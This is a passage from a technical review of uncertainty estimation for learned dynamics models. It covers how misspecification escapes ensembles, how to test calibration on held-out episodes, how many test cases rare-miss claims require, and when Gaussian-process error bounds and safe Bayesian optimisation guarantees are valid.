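The error f − μ can come from a shortage of data or from misspecification, where no model in the assumed class matches the true dynamics. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the error caused by misspecification.

Suppose a push of strength a, between 0 and 1, moves the cart a² metres on average, with the same 0.10 m of noise. Each network in an ensemble can represent only a straight line with constant noise variance. Given unlimited data spread evenly over a, the networks all converge to the same line, a − 1/6. Their disagreement is therefore zero even at full strength, where they predict 0.83 m but the cart moves 1 m on average.

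The networks fit their noise variance to the residuals, so their noise estimate includes the error and rises from 0.10 m to 0.125 m. The 95% intervals then cover about 95% of next states overall, but only 78% for full-strength pushes. A test of overall coverage would therefore pass this model with σ = 0. A test using the product of residuals from repeated pushes would fail it, because that product measures f − μ whatever the cause.

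*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) draws the same conclusion about ensembles in general: their members come from one class of models, so their epistemic estimates leave out misspecification. According to *DEUP* (Lahlou et al., 2021), the variance of a Bayesian posterior also leaves out misspecification and bias, so a learner that relies on it can be confidently wrong. When Johnson and colleagues trained a GP classifier and an ensemble on a large dataset from a function that didn't fit the models' assumptions, both became highly confident in wrong answers. On a harder version of the image task, the ensemble's squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148 while its estimated variance stayed at 0.014.

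Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that misspecification matters even for large neural networks, which can approximate almost any function but are still biased in practice because data are finite and training favours simple functions. They trained an ensemble on a curve with a steep, wiggly part that had almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the wiggles in the same way, so they disagreed little there and their noise estimate was too high. For an agent, this mistake makes the margin for f too small and wrongly suggests that more data would not help.

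### Is the split well defined?

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. These estimates miss bias and typically capture only part of the variation between possible models. For example, comparing networks that differ only in their starting weights doesn't show how predictions would change with different data. Other critics question the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues report that Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) stress that definitions of the two can contradict each other, and that Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) found that estimates of the two are often highly correlated.

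One argument for separating ignorance from noise is that the model's error, f − μ, is a definite number once the engineer has fixed the state, the action and the trial conditions. Enough repeated trials would measure it to any desired accuracy. A correlation between estimates of ignorance and noise shows that the estimators are poor, but the error is still well defined. A safety bound also doesn't need to distinguish bias from lack of data, as long as βσ covers both.

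The weak point is that "the conditions of the trial" is ambiguous. The response of Schiffer and Janson's drone, for example, depends on the day's weather. If an engineer repeats a manoeuvre 100 times in one afternoon, all the trials share the same weather, so its effect is part of f, and a model that ignores it is wrong about f. If the engineer spreads the 100 trials over a year, the same effect looks like noise. Both ways of splitting the error are consistent, but they give different values of σ. An agent that has to avoid a collision this afternoon needs the single-afternoon split, because today's weather will push it off course in the same direction on every attempt.

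## How is calibration measured on held-out data, and how much data does that take?

Engineers often have only a log of ordinary transitions, with no repeated pushes and no access to f. They can still use the log to test the total calibration of σ² and v together. When the noise is much smaller than σ, as it was for the cart approaching the wall, this is almost a test of σ alone.

### The test procedure

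1. Set aside whole episodes for testing. Never divide the transitions of one episode between training and testing.
2. Fit the model to the other episodes. If the model also needs recalibration, use a third set of episodes for that. Malik and colleagues advise running the diagnostics on data that neither training nor recalibration has touched.
3. For each test transition, compute μ, σ² and v from the recorded state and action.
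4. Compute the standardised residual, z = (s′ − μ) / √(σ² + v), for each coordinate of the next state.
5. Compute the diagnostics for all test transitions together, then for each region of states and actions.

The first step matters because neighbouring rows of a log are nearly identical. At 50 readings per second, a cart moving at 1 m/s travels 2 cm between rows. If the engineer splits the rows at random, almost every test row has a training row 2 cm away, so the test would cover only the places where prediction is easiest. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) gives a similar reason for calibrating a GP on data kept out of its training.

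Errors in the data file or evaluation code can also spoil the test. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined the public code and data for a learned dynamics model of a four-legged robot. The data file joined ten episodes without marking the boundaries, so 352 of 9,961 training windows spanned two episodes. The evaluation code also fed the model the previous step's action, which raised its one-step error by 55%.

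### What each diagnostic measures

If the model is calibrated, the values of z have mean 0 and variance 1. A variance of 9 means errors are typically three times as large as predicted. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, recommends this test for models that report only a standard deviation, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. But the variance is an average, so residuals that are too large in one region can cancel residuals that are too small in another.

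To check the whole predicted distribution, the engineer computes the probability integral transform, u = F(s′), which is the predicted probability of a value no larger than the one that occurred. For a calibrated model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its histogram is flat. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a U shape often means the predictions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a triangle means they are biased. A histogram can look flat even when every forecast is wrong, as it does for their version of Hamill's forecaster.

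The reliability curve uses the same values of u. It plots the fraction p̂ of test cases with u ≤ p for each of several probabilities p, and a calibrated model produces the line p̂ = p. Malik and colleagues (2019) summarize the curve with a calibration loss, Σ (p̂ − p)². *Towards Safe World Models*, an October 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, still lists the Malik paper as the representative work on evaluating the model itself.

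This loss is least sensitive to rare large errors, which matter most for safety. Suppose the model predicts that 0.1% of outcomes will exceed a limit, but 1% do. This gap of 0.009 adds 0.00008 to the loss. A harmless gap of 0.05 at the median adds 0.0025, about 30 times as much.

Measuring coverage at several levels, such as 68%, 95% and 99.9%, directly shows how well the tails of the predicted distribution are calibrated. However, coverage counts a miss by a millimetre the same as a miss by a metre. It also can't exceed 100%, so, as Pernot notes, once the intervals contain every test outcome, coverage doesn't measure how much too wide they are.

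The error-to-spread ratio is the mean absolute error divided by the mean predicted standard deviation. For a calibrated Gaussian model it is √(2/π), or about 0.80, because the average distance of a Gaussian variable from its mean is 0.80 standard deviations. Singh warns that a model with a ratio of 1 is therefore miscalibrated. Its errors are 25% larger than its predicted standard deviations imply. Like the variance of z, the ratio can look correct when a model is overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others.

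Negative log-likelihood is the logarithmic score applied to the test data. Its value means little by itself because it depends on the units. Recording the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres adds 4.6 to the score of every transition without changing the model. The score is also sensitive to outliers, since a single residual with z = 10 adds 50 to the total.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is less sensitive to outliers. It measures the squared distance between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the actual outcome:

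CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ s′])² dx

where the bracketed term is 1 if x is at least s′ and 0 otherwise. The score has the same unit as the outcome, and for a prediction without any uncertainty it equals the absolute error. Its weakness for safety is that it penalizes overconfidence lightly. With Gaussian errors, a standard deviation three times too small raises the expected CRPS by 16%, while one three times too large raises it by 47%. An engineer who chooses between those two models by CRPS will pick the overconfident one, whereas the logarithmic score favours the cautious one.

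### Several dimensions together

A next state usually has several coordinates, and each can look fine separately when the combination is very unlikely. The Mahalanobis distance tests them together:

D² = (s′ − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (s′ − μ)

Here s′ and μ are vectors, and V is the predicted covariance matrix of the error. If the model is right and Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of coordinates.

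Suppose the model predicts that the errors in the cart's position and speed have a correlation of 0.9, so they should usually have the same sign. In one test transition, the position is 1.5 standard deviations too high and the speed is 1.5 too low. Neither error is unusual on its own, but the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 45. If the model were correct, D² would exceed 6 only 5% of the time. If both errors had been 1.5 too high, D² would have been 2.4.

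The same formula works for one coordinate at several test inputs, using a GP's predicted covariance between its errors. *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) applies it to a GP that approximates a simple noise-free function. The GP's 95% intervals contained the true value at 23 of 25 test inputs, and the sum of the squared standardised residuals was 24.4, close to the expected 25. But D², which also had an expected value of 25, was 70.4. The GP had overestimated how similar the function's values were at neighbouring inputs, which no test that treated the inputs separately could reveal. *Multivariate emulation of computer simulators* (2015) extends these diagnostics to models with several outputs.

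mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a validation guide from a GP software project, treats a D² beyond the upper or lower 5% point as suggestive of failure, and one beyond the 0.1% point as clear evidence. Passing is weaker evidence, especially with noisy data. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (2019) describes a bad model of a noisy simulator that the usual diagnostics did not flag with 50 test points. One faint warning was that no standardised residual exceeded 2 in size, which happens about 10% of the time with a calibrated Gaussian model.

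### Ranking errors and sizing them

An uncertainty estimate can be larger where errors are larger but still be the wrong size everywhere, or it can be the right size on average but not help distinguish good predictions from bad ones. The invented results below compare two models that make the same predictions for six pushes but report different standard deviations. All values are in centimetres, and the noise is negligible.

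| Push | Absolute error | σ, model A | σ, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| **Rank correlation with error** | | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| **Error-to-spread ratio** | | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| **Errors within 1σ** | | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| **Errors within 2σ** | | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

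Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the errors with the order of the standard deviations. Model A's standard deviations rank the pushes exactly by error, but even its 2σ intervals never contain the true outcome. Model B has the ideal error-to-spread ratio and about the right coverage, but its standard deviations don't help predict which pushes will have large errors.

A larger confidence multiplier can compensate for model A's mistake. With β = 4.7, model A's intervals contain all six errors, and the average margin is 3.1 cm. Model B needs only β = 1.9, but its average margin is 6.3 cm, about twice as wide, because its σ is large for the wrong pushes. However, an engineer who trusts model A's σ and uses β = 2 has no protection.

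Real models can behave like model A. In Singh's test, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error over 100 steps, but its 1σ intervals covered 4.6% of outcomes instead of 68%. Rank correlation can also be high just because error and σ both grow with the number of steps predicted. Singh tested for this and found that disagreement ranked the errors better than a step counter did.

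Even a calibrated model should not be expected to show a perfect rank correlation between σ and error size, because predictions with a large σ will often have a small error by luck, as *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) points out. In Pernot's simulated data, where the uncertainty was exactly right, the rank correlation was only 0.49. If the correct σ is the same everywhere, it cannot rank the errors at all. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) therefore advises against validating a model by this correlation alone, and *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) found it unstable on small test sets.

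A better check of both properties is to sort the test cases by σ, divide them into groups, and compare the predicted and actual root-mean-square error in each group. Model B fails this check. For the three pushes with the smallest σ, the predicted error is 2.3 cm and the actual error is 4.2 cm. For the other three, the predicted error is 4.5 cm and the actual error is 2.0 cm. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) divides the gap in each group by the predicted error and averages the results over the groups.

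Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared the common metrics on 26 datasets and found that many gave conflicting results on whether the same adjustment had improved a model. They warn that this lets researchers pick a metric that makes their method look good. They judged ENCE one of the two most dependable metrics, whereas *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, which compared four metrics, found that calibration error needed the fewest samples to be stable. Pernot's distinction between the two approaches helps explain the difference. The reliability curve tests average calibration, while grouping by σ tests the stricter requirement that errors match the predicted uncertainty at each value of σ.

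### How many cases a test needs

Checking ordinary coverage levels takes a manageable amount of data. Pernot calculates that distinguishing 90% coverage from a 95% target with 80% power takes about 200 independent cases. Detecting a gap of one percentage point takes more than 2,000.

Safety usually requires much rarer misses, and the best possible result is then a test with no misses at all. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

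q ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. Under the same rule, a dynamics model needs about 3,000 independent cases without a miss to support 99.9% coverage, and about 6,000 to support the 99.95% that a 100-step run needed in the earlier example.

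A model that only just achieves 99.9% coverage has a 95% chance of failing this test by missing at least once in 3,000 cases. To pass nine times out of ten, a model needs a true miss rate of about one in 28,000. An engineer who plans to allow one miss needs about 4,700 cases, or about 6,300 to allow two. These numbers hold only if the engineer fixes the size of the test beforehand, because extending it whenever a miss turns up gives the model extra chances to pass.

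Measuring the standard deviation on a few hundred cases and reading the 99.9% interval, ±3.29 standard deviations, from a Gaussian table takes less data, but the interval can miss too often if the errors aren't Gaussian. Suppose 2% of pushes have errors five times as large as the rest, perhaps because a wheel slips, and the model reports one standard deviation that is correct for all pushes together. The variance of z is then exactly 1, and the 95% interval contains 97% of outcomes, so the model seems slightly cautious. But its 99.9% interval misses 0.85% of outcomes, more than eight times the expected 0.1%.

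### Why steps are not independent cases

A log of 10,000 transitions sounds ample for a test that needs 3,000. But steps in the same episode share errors about f, so the log is worth far fewer independent cases. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of steps in each episode and r is the correlation between misses at two steps of the same episode. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps with r = 0.1 are worth about 99 independent cases. Even r = 0.01 leaves only about 910.

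Singh's dataset had this shape, with 10,000 rows from ten 20-second episodes. For predictions over 400 steps, Singh used 20 non-overlapping trajectories as the sample. He computed a confidence interval by resampling whole trajectories, which keeps correlated steps together. Even if none of the 20 had contained a miss, the 95% upper limit on the fraction of trajectories with a miss would have been 14%.

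With four trajectories, few comparisons can be conclusive. If two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any given trajectory, and the same model would do better on all four with probability 2/16, or 1/8. That is the smallest possible two-sided p-value, however large the differences are.

In the special case where the model has f exactly right and the noise at each step is independent, the one-step residuals are independent too. Correlation between successive residuals is therefore a useful diagnostic, because it indicates either an error in f or noise that persists, such as a long gust. Gneiting and colleagues note, however, that even an ideal forecast k steps ahead can have correlated errors up to k − 1 steps apart, because the forecasts share some of the same disturbances.

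Whole episodes may be dependent too. Fifty drone flights on one afternoon share the same weather, so if the drone has to fly on many days, a day is closer to an independent sample than a single flight is.

### Testing near the constraint

Average results can hide a failure near the wall, so the engineer has to repeat the diagnostics there. Of the 1,000 test transitions in the earlier example, 50 were near the wall. Even if those 50 were independent and the intervals had contained every outcome, the upper limit on the miss rate there would be about 6%. Supporting 99.9% coverage near the wall takes 3,000 independent cases from that region, which means 60,000 cases in total if 5% of the log comes from there.

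The engineer can collect more data near the wall, but this means driving the machine close to its limit before anyone has shown that the model is reliable there. The test should also count misses towards the wall separately from misses away from it. If the cart stops short of the predicted interval, the interval has failed, but the cart has not hit the wall.

Useful ways to define regions include distance from the constraint, action size and the size of σ. Bastos and O'Hagan plotted the residuals against each input. The two largest occurred where one input was low and the other high, which suggested that the training data had missed that corner of the input space. They stress that test inputs must cover every part of the space where the model will be used.

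Testing more regions raises the chance of a false alarm. If an engineer tests 20 regions at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated model has a 64% chance of failing at least one test, assuming the tests are independent. Claims of safety need a similar correction for the number of regions. To state with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99.9% in all 20 regions, the engineer needs about 6,000 cases in each region with no misses, or 120,000 altogether. Pernot warns that if the regions are too small, each may pass only because it has too few cases to reveal a failure, even when the model fails on the full dataset.

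The number of regions also grows rapidly with the number of inputs. A cart with a pole has four state variables and one action. Dividing each into five ranges gives 3,125 regions, and 3,000 cases in each would require more than nine million cases.

### What a finite test leaves open

Even if the engineer does all this and finds no misses, the uniform error bound could still fail in a small part of some region. If that part receives 0.1% of test cases on average, there is a 5% chance that none of 3,000 independent cases will land in it. The chance rises to 74% if the part receives 0.01%.

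Testing on a grid bounds the error f − μ between test points only if the engineer already knows a limit on how fast that error can change. With tests every 10 cm, every position on the track is within 5 cm of a tested one. If the error changes by at most 1 cm per 10 cm of track, an extra margin of 0.5 cm covers the positions in between. A 2 m track needs 21 test positions. With five inputs and 21 values of each, the grid has about four million points, and each needs enough repeats to average out the noise.

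## When are a Gaussian process's error bounds valid?

For a GP, the kernel can supply the missing limit on how fast the error changes between tested inputs. A theorem gives a confidence multiplier β for which the uniform error bound holds, under assumptions about the kernel, the function f and the noise. This β is usually much larger than the value of 2 that engineers tend to set by hand.

### Why the GP's own 95% interval is not enough

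If f is a random draw from the GP's prior, the usual interval μ(z) ± 1.96σ(z) contains f(z) with 95% probability at any single input z, but this probability does not hold for all inputs simultaneously.

In the kernel exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), the length scale ℓ sets how quickly f can vary. With ℓ = 10 cm, the values of f at positions 30 cm apart have a correlation of only 0.01. Seven such positions fit on a 2 m track, and before any data arrive, the chance that all seven 95% intervals contain the true value of f is about 0.95⁷, or 70%. A cart with a pole has five inputs, and seven values of each give 16,807 combinations, so at least one interval is practically certain to miss the true value.

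*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) points out two further gaps. The GP changes with every new transition, so the bound has to hold across all the updates. The bound also has to hold for one fixed f, but an f that varies more sharply than the prior suggests gets the same narrow interval as a smooth one.

In *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) use the GP's formulas but assume that f is a fixed function of limited complexity, rather than a sample from the GP prior.

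### How the norm measures complexity

Every kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs:

f(z) = Σ αᵢ k(z, xᵢ)

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second line defines the squared norm of f, and the other members of the space are limits of such sums. The theorem assumes a known bound B with ‖f‖ ≤ B, where f stands for the difference between the true dynamics and the prior guess. If k(z, z) = 1, the bound has two consequences:

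|f(z)| ≤ B

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ B √(2 − 2k(z, z′))

So B limits both the size of f and its steepness. B must be at least 2.3 if f rises from −1 to 1 over one length scale, and at least 20 if it does so over a tenth of a length scale. A function with a sudden jump, which a foot striking the ground can cause, is outside the function space of every continuous kernel, so no finite B is large enough.

### Deriving the bound

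Take a prior mean of zero and let h(z) = (K + λ²I)⁻¹k(z). These are the weights the GP gives to the recorded values, so μ(z) = Σ hᵢ(z)yᵢ. Each yᵢ is f(zᵢ) plus a disturbance wᵢ, so the error splits into two parts:

f(z) − μ(z) = [f(z) − Σ hᵢ(z) f(zᵢ)] − Σ hᵢ(z) wᵢ

The part in brackets would remain even without noise, because the agent has not tried every input. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, bound it as follows:

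1. In an RKHS, f(z) equals the inner product of f with the function k(·, z).
2. The bracket is therefore the inner product of f with k(·, z) − Σ hᵢ(z) k(·, zᵢ).
3. An inner product is at most the product of the two norms. The norm of f is at most B, and the squared norm of the other function works out to σ²(z) − λ² Σ hᵢ(z)².
4. The bracket is therefore at most B √(σ²(z) − λ² Σ hᵢ(z)²), which is at most Bσ(z).

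Applying the inequality in step 3 to the noise part gives

|Σ hᵢ(z) wᵢ| ≤ (σ(z)/λ) √G, where G = wᵀK(K + λ²I)⁻¹w

G is a single number for the whole dataset and doesn't depend on z, so a limit on G controls the noise part at every input at once.

It remains to limit G at all times. The theorem assumes that the noise is conditionally R-sub-Gaussian. This means that, whatever has happened so far, the next disturbance averages zero and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, prove that the quantity

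M = exp(G / (2R²)) / √det(I + K/λ²)

is then a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value is never higher than its current value. M starts at 1, like a gambler who begins with one coin and never gets a game in her favour. Her chance of ever holding 100 coins is at most 1%. In general, M has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, a result known as Ville's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, G therefore stays below 2R² [½ ln det(I + K/λ²) + ln(1/δ)] forever. Adding the two parts gives

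β = B + (R/λ) √(2 [½ ln det(I + K/λ²) + ln(1/δ)])

The argument allows the agent to choose each action in the light of earlier results, as an exploring agent does.

This form goes back to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. Whitehouse and colleagues say their theorem is more or less equivalent to a corollary in the thesis, and that the central papers on the subject had overlooked this corollary. Fiedler and colleagues print the multiplier with the determinant instead of its square root, although their next line of algebra requires the square root. The printed version is still valid, but wider than necessary.

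Chowdhury and Gopalan had derived a similar multiplier:

β = B + R √(2 [γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)])

Here γ is the maximum information gain, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ²) over all choices of the same number of inputs. The version with γ applies to a GP with λ of about 1 or more. The determinant form uses the inputs the agent has tried, so software can compute it directly from the kernel matrix.

### What β comes to

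Suppose B = 2, R = λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and half the log-determinant is 10. The determinant form gives

β = 2 + √(2 × (10 + 4.61)) = 2 + 5.4 = 7.4

The table compares this with other choices, again using a maximum information gain of 10. The last row is an older multiplier by Srinivas and colleagues, √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), evaluated at step t = 100.

| Multiplier | β | Margin if σ = 3 cm |
|---|---|---|
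| Set by hand | 2 | 6 cm |
| Determinant form | 7.4 | 22 cm |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 7.6 | 23 cm |
| Determinant form without the square root | 9.0 | 27 cm |
| Srinivas and colleagues | 1,531 | 46 m |

Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a controller's settings by trial while trying never to let performance fall below a threshold. The original version of SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for this, relied on the Srinivas bound for its proof. A 46 m margin is useless on a 2 m track, which helps explain why programmers chose β themselves. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used such heuristics. These void the guarantee, and they caused practical safety problems in the group's simulations.

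With β = 7.4, the cart from the earlier example could not push. Its predicted position is 0.90 m with σ = 0.03 m, so the upper end of the interval would be 1.12 m, past the wall at 1.00 m. To get back to a 6 cm margin, σ would have to fall from 3 cm to 0.8 cm, which takes roughly 14 times as much data nearby if σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data.

β also grows as the agent explores. With k(z, z) = 1 and λ = 0.1, one measurement at a new, distant input adds 2.3 to half the log-determinant, whereas 100 measurements at a single input add only 4.6 in total. An agent that has visited 100 well-separated inputs has reached about 231. With R = λ, its β is then 23.7.

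### Which assumptions can a user check?

No dataset can confirm that f lies in the kernel's function space, because with the usual kernels, every finite set of values at distinct inputs is matched by some function in the space. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider the assumption generally harmless. For many kernels, the space contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous f. But the norms of these functions can grow without limit as the approximation improves, so the difficulty shifts to choosing B. The space can also leave out very simple functions. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, had to add a linear kernel to the kernel above because its space doesn't contain straight lines.

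Engineers can't confirm from data that B, the assumed bound on f's RKHS norm, is large enough, because f may have a sharp bump where the agent has never been. They can only rule out a value of B as too small, if every function that fits the data within the noise has a larger norm. They also have little basis for guessing B, since the facts they may know, such as a motor's maximum force or a cart's mass, don't translate easily into an RKHS norm.

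SafeOpt can fail if the norm bound B is guessed too low or too high. In a one-dimensional test by Tokmak and colleagues where the true norm was 5, it chose unsafe inputs with B = 1. With B = 25, it explored so cautiously that it didn't find the optimum in the available steps.

Noise that averages zero and never exceeds R in size is R-sub-Gaussian, so a physical limit on the disturbance satisfies the condition on the tails. The requirement that the noise average zero whatever happened before is harder to meet. A gust that lasts several steps violates it, and so does a sensor with a constant offset. Correlated residuals can reveal the gust, but the GP will learn the offset as part of f.

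*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) adds that probabilistic bounds of this kind hold only for datasets that keep growing. An agent that throws away old transitions to save computation loses the guarantee.

The theorem assumes that the length scale and other kernel settings are fixed in advance, but engineers usually fit them to the data. A length scale that is too long is especially dangerous. For example, the function f(x) = exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 under a kernel with length scale 1, but norm 1.9 under one with length scale 1.4. At length scales of √2 (about 1.41) or more, its norm is infinite and no B is valid. Reducing the length scale from 1 to 0.5 raises the norm only to 1.2, although the agent then needs more data because each measurement gives less information about nearby points.

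Jagdt and colleagues fit the hyperparameters to an initial dataset from a region known to be safe and keep them fixed during exploration, so later noise can't influence the kernel. Strictly, this still doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because they use the initial data both to fit the kernel and to condition the GP.

### Replacing the assumptions

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) avoid B by returning to the Bayesian reading. They require the interval to hold at every point of a fine grid and cover the gaps using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. For M grid points and a fixed dataset, the multiplier is √(2 ln(M/δ)), plus a small allowance for the gaps. With δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 4.8 for 1,000 points. Five inputs with 1,000 values each give 10¹⁵ points, yet the multiplier rises only to 8.8.

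With the usual kernels, a random draw from the prior has an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1, so the Bayesian assumption is not a weaker form of the norm assumption.

When the hyperparameters are unknown, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) start from a prior over the length scales and use the data to find a range that contains the true ones with high probability. They then widen the interval so that it is valid for every length scale in that range. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss choose separate hyperparameters for the interval, making it as narrow as possible while its stated coverage matches the frequency observed on held-out data. This gives predictive calibration, but not a uniform error bound.

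#### Estimating the norm from data

The norm of the GP's mean tends to approach ‖f‖ from below, so using it as the bound B can make the error bounds too narrow. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) correct for this by generating random functions that pass through the data, up to the noise, and vary freely elsewhere. They require B to be at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin for sampling error. Their guarantee assumes that the expected norm of the random functions is at least ‖f‖.

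The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues sets B to a high-ranking norm instead of the average. It generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm and may discard almost 80 of the largest before taking the next norm as B. With 99% confidence, this B is large enough with probability at least 90%. Combined with δ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, so most of the allowed risk comes from the estimate of B.

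In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the method underestimated the norm twice. On a real Furuta pendulum, which balances a rod on a rotating arm, it improved the controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

The guarantee assumes that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially puts them in the Bayesian setting. The 200 test functions were random sums of kernel copies, much like the functions the method generates, so the test gives little evidence of how the method would perform on a machine whose dynamics look different.

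Their multiplier β is also scaled incorrectly for their GP. Their GP formulas add R² to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, but the printed β is correct for a GP that adds R. With their R = 0.01, the noise part of β is at least ten times too small for the GP as written. Anyone who copies a multiplier from a paper has to check that its λ matches the λ that the GP adds to the diagonal.

#### Using a Lipschitz constant instead

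Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which decides which inputs are safe without using the norm. It needs a Lipschitz constant L for f and a limit E on the size of the noise. If a measurement at one input gives y, then f at any input a distance d away lies between y − E − Ld and y + E + Ld. The GP only helps to decide which of the safe inputs to try next, so a bad kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

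Suppose a push of strength 0.5 brings the cart to 0.80 m, the noise is at most 0.01 m, and the final position changes by at most 0.5 m per unit of push. Then a push of 0.7 from the same starting state takes the cart no further than 0.80 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.91 m, which is short of the wall.

In experiments on several classes of functions, LoSBO was safe and performed better than the leading alternative. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and E are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. This is true if the estimate has to come from data alone, but an engineer can often derive a limit on L from physics, such as the motor's maximum force divided by the cart's mass. There is no comparable calculation for B.

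### Bounds for other kinds of noise

The determinant form is needlessly wide far from the data. There, μ is close to zero and σ is close to 1, so with B = 2 the error can be at most about 2. The bound is 7.4 because it also multiplies the noise part by σ. But noise in the recorded data barely affects these predictions, since the weights h are close to zero.

Teutsch and colleagues therefore keep the two parts separate and bound the noise part through the size of h. They need a grid over the inputs to make the result uniform, but they can handle several types of noise, including some with heavier tails than a Gaussian. In simulations with bounded noise and up to 1,000 data points, their uncertainty region was smaller than that of the determinant form in every setting they tried, and the advantage grew as the number of input dimensions increased from one to three.

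They also tested the bounds in a simulated control task, where a controller had to keep the next state of a one-dimensional system above a limit. The score was the share of 1,000 test states in which the controller could find an action that the bound certified as safe. With sub-Gaussian noise, the determinant form scored lowest of the three bounds. With heavier-tailed chi-squared noise, the bound designed for that type of noise ended at 71.6%. Another of their bounds, which cuts off extreme measurements, fell to 0% after 50 data points. Neither a bound that used only the noise variance nor an older bound for heavy tails ever certified an action in any test state.

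The score measures how much the controller may do, not how often it breaks the limit. It also depends on B, which Teutsch and colleagues set to 1. The unknown function was exp(−x²) sin(10x), which reaches 0.98 and −0.98 at two inputs 0.31 apart. Under their kernel, the correlation between those inputs is almost zero, so these two values alone require a norm of at least √(0.98² + 0.98²), or about 1.4. The full norm is about 2.4, so B = 1 is too small and the theorem doesn't cover this experiment. A valid B would lower the scores. B is even easier to get wrong on a real machine, where the function isn't known as it is in this benchmark.

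The theorem also assumes that the inputs are fixed in advance, whereas an exploring agent chooses each input based on earlier noisy results. The determinant form allows for that dependence.

Lahr and colleagues compute error bounds that don't rely on probability. They assume a limit on the size of the noise and find the largest and smallest values f(z) could have, given the data, the noise limit and B. The noise can be correlated, biased or even chosen by an adversary. The drawback is that it need not average out. If a steady wind could push the cart up to 1 cm either way in every trial, 100 identical results still leave f uncertain by 1 cm either way. If the noise were independent and averaged zero, the same 100 results would reduce the uncertainty from noise to a tenth of what a single result leaves.

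A simulated example applied the bound to a quadrotor, estimating how its unexplained acceleration depended on its tilt. The assumed wind could be eight times as strong horizontally as vertically. Methods that allow only one limit for both directions had to use the stronger wind for both, which made their bounds wider. With 1,000 measurements, computing the tightest bound exactly took about 300 seconds on average. Stopping after 100 steps of gradient descent took about 5 seconds and gave a somewhat wider bound, which was still valid because every step produces a valid bound. The example tested only estimation, and no controller used the result.

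### Bounds for large datasets

Most of the approximations that make GPs fast enough for large datasets have no uniform error bound. Jagdt and colleagues provide one for an approximation that replaces the kernel with a finite set of sine and cosine waves at fixed frequencies. The computation needed for a prediction then depends on the number of waves instead of the number of transitions. Their bound has the determinant form plus two terms for the part of f that the chosen waves can't represent. Both terms shrink as the number of waves grows.

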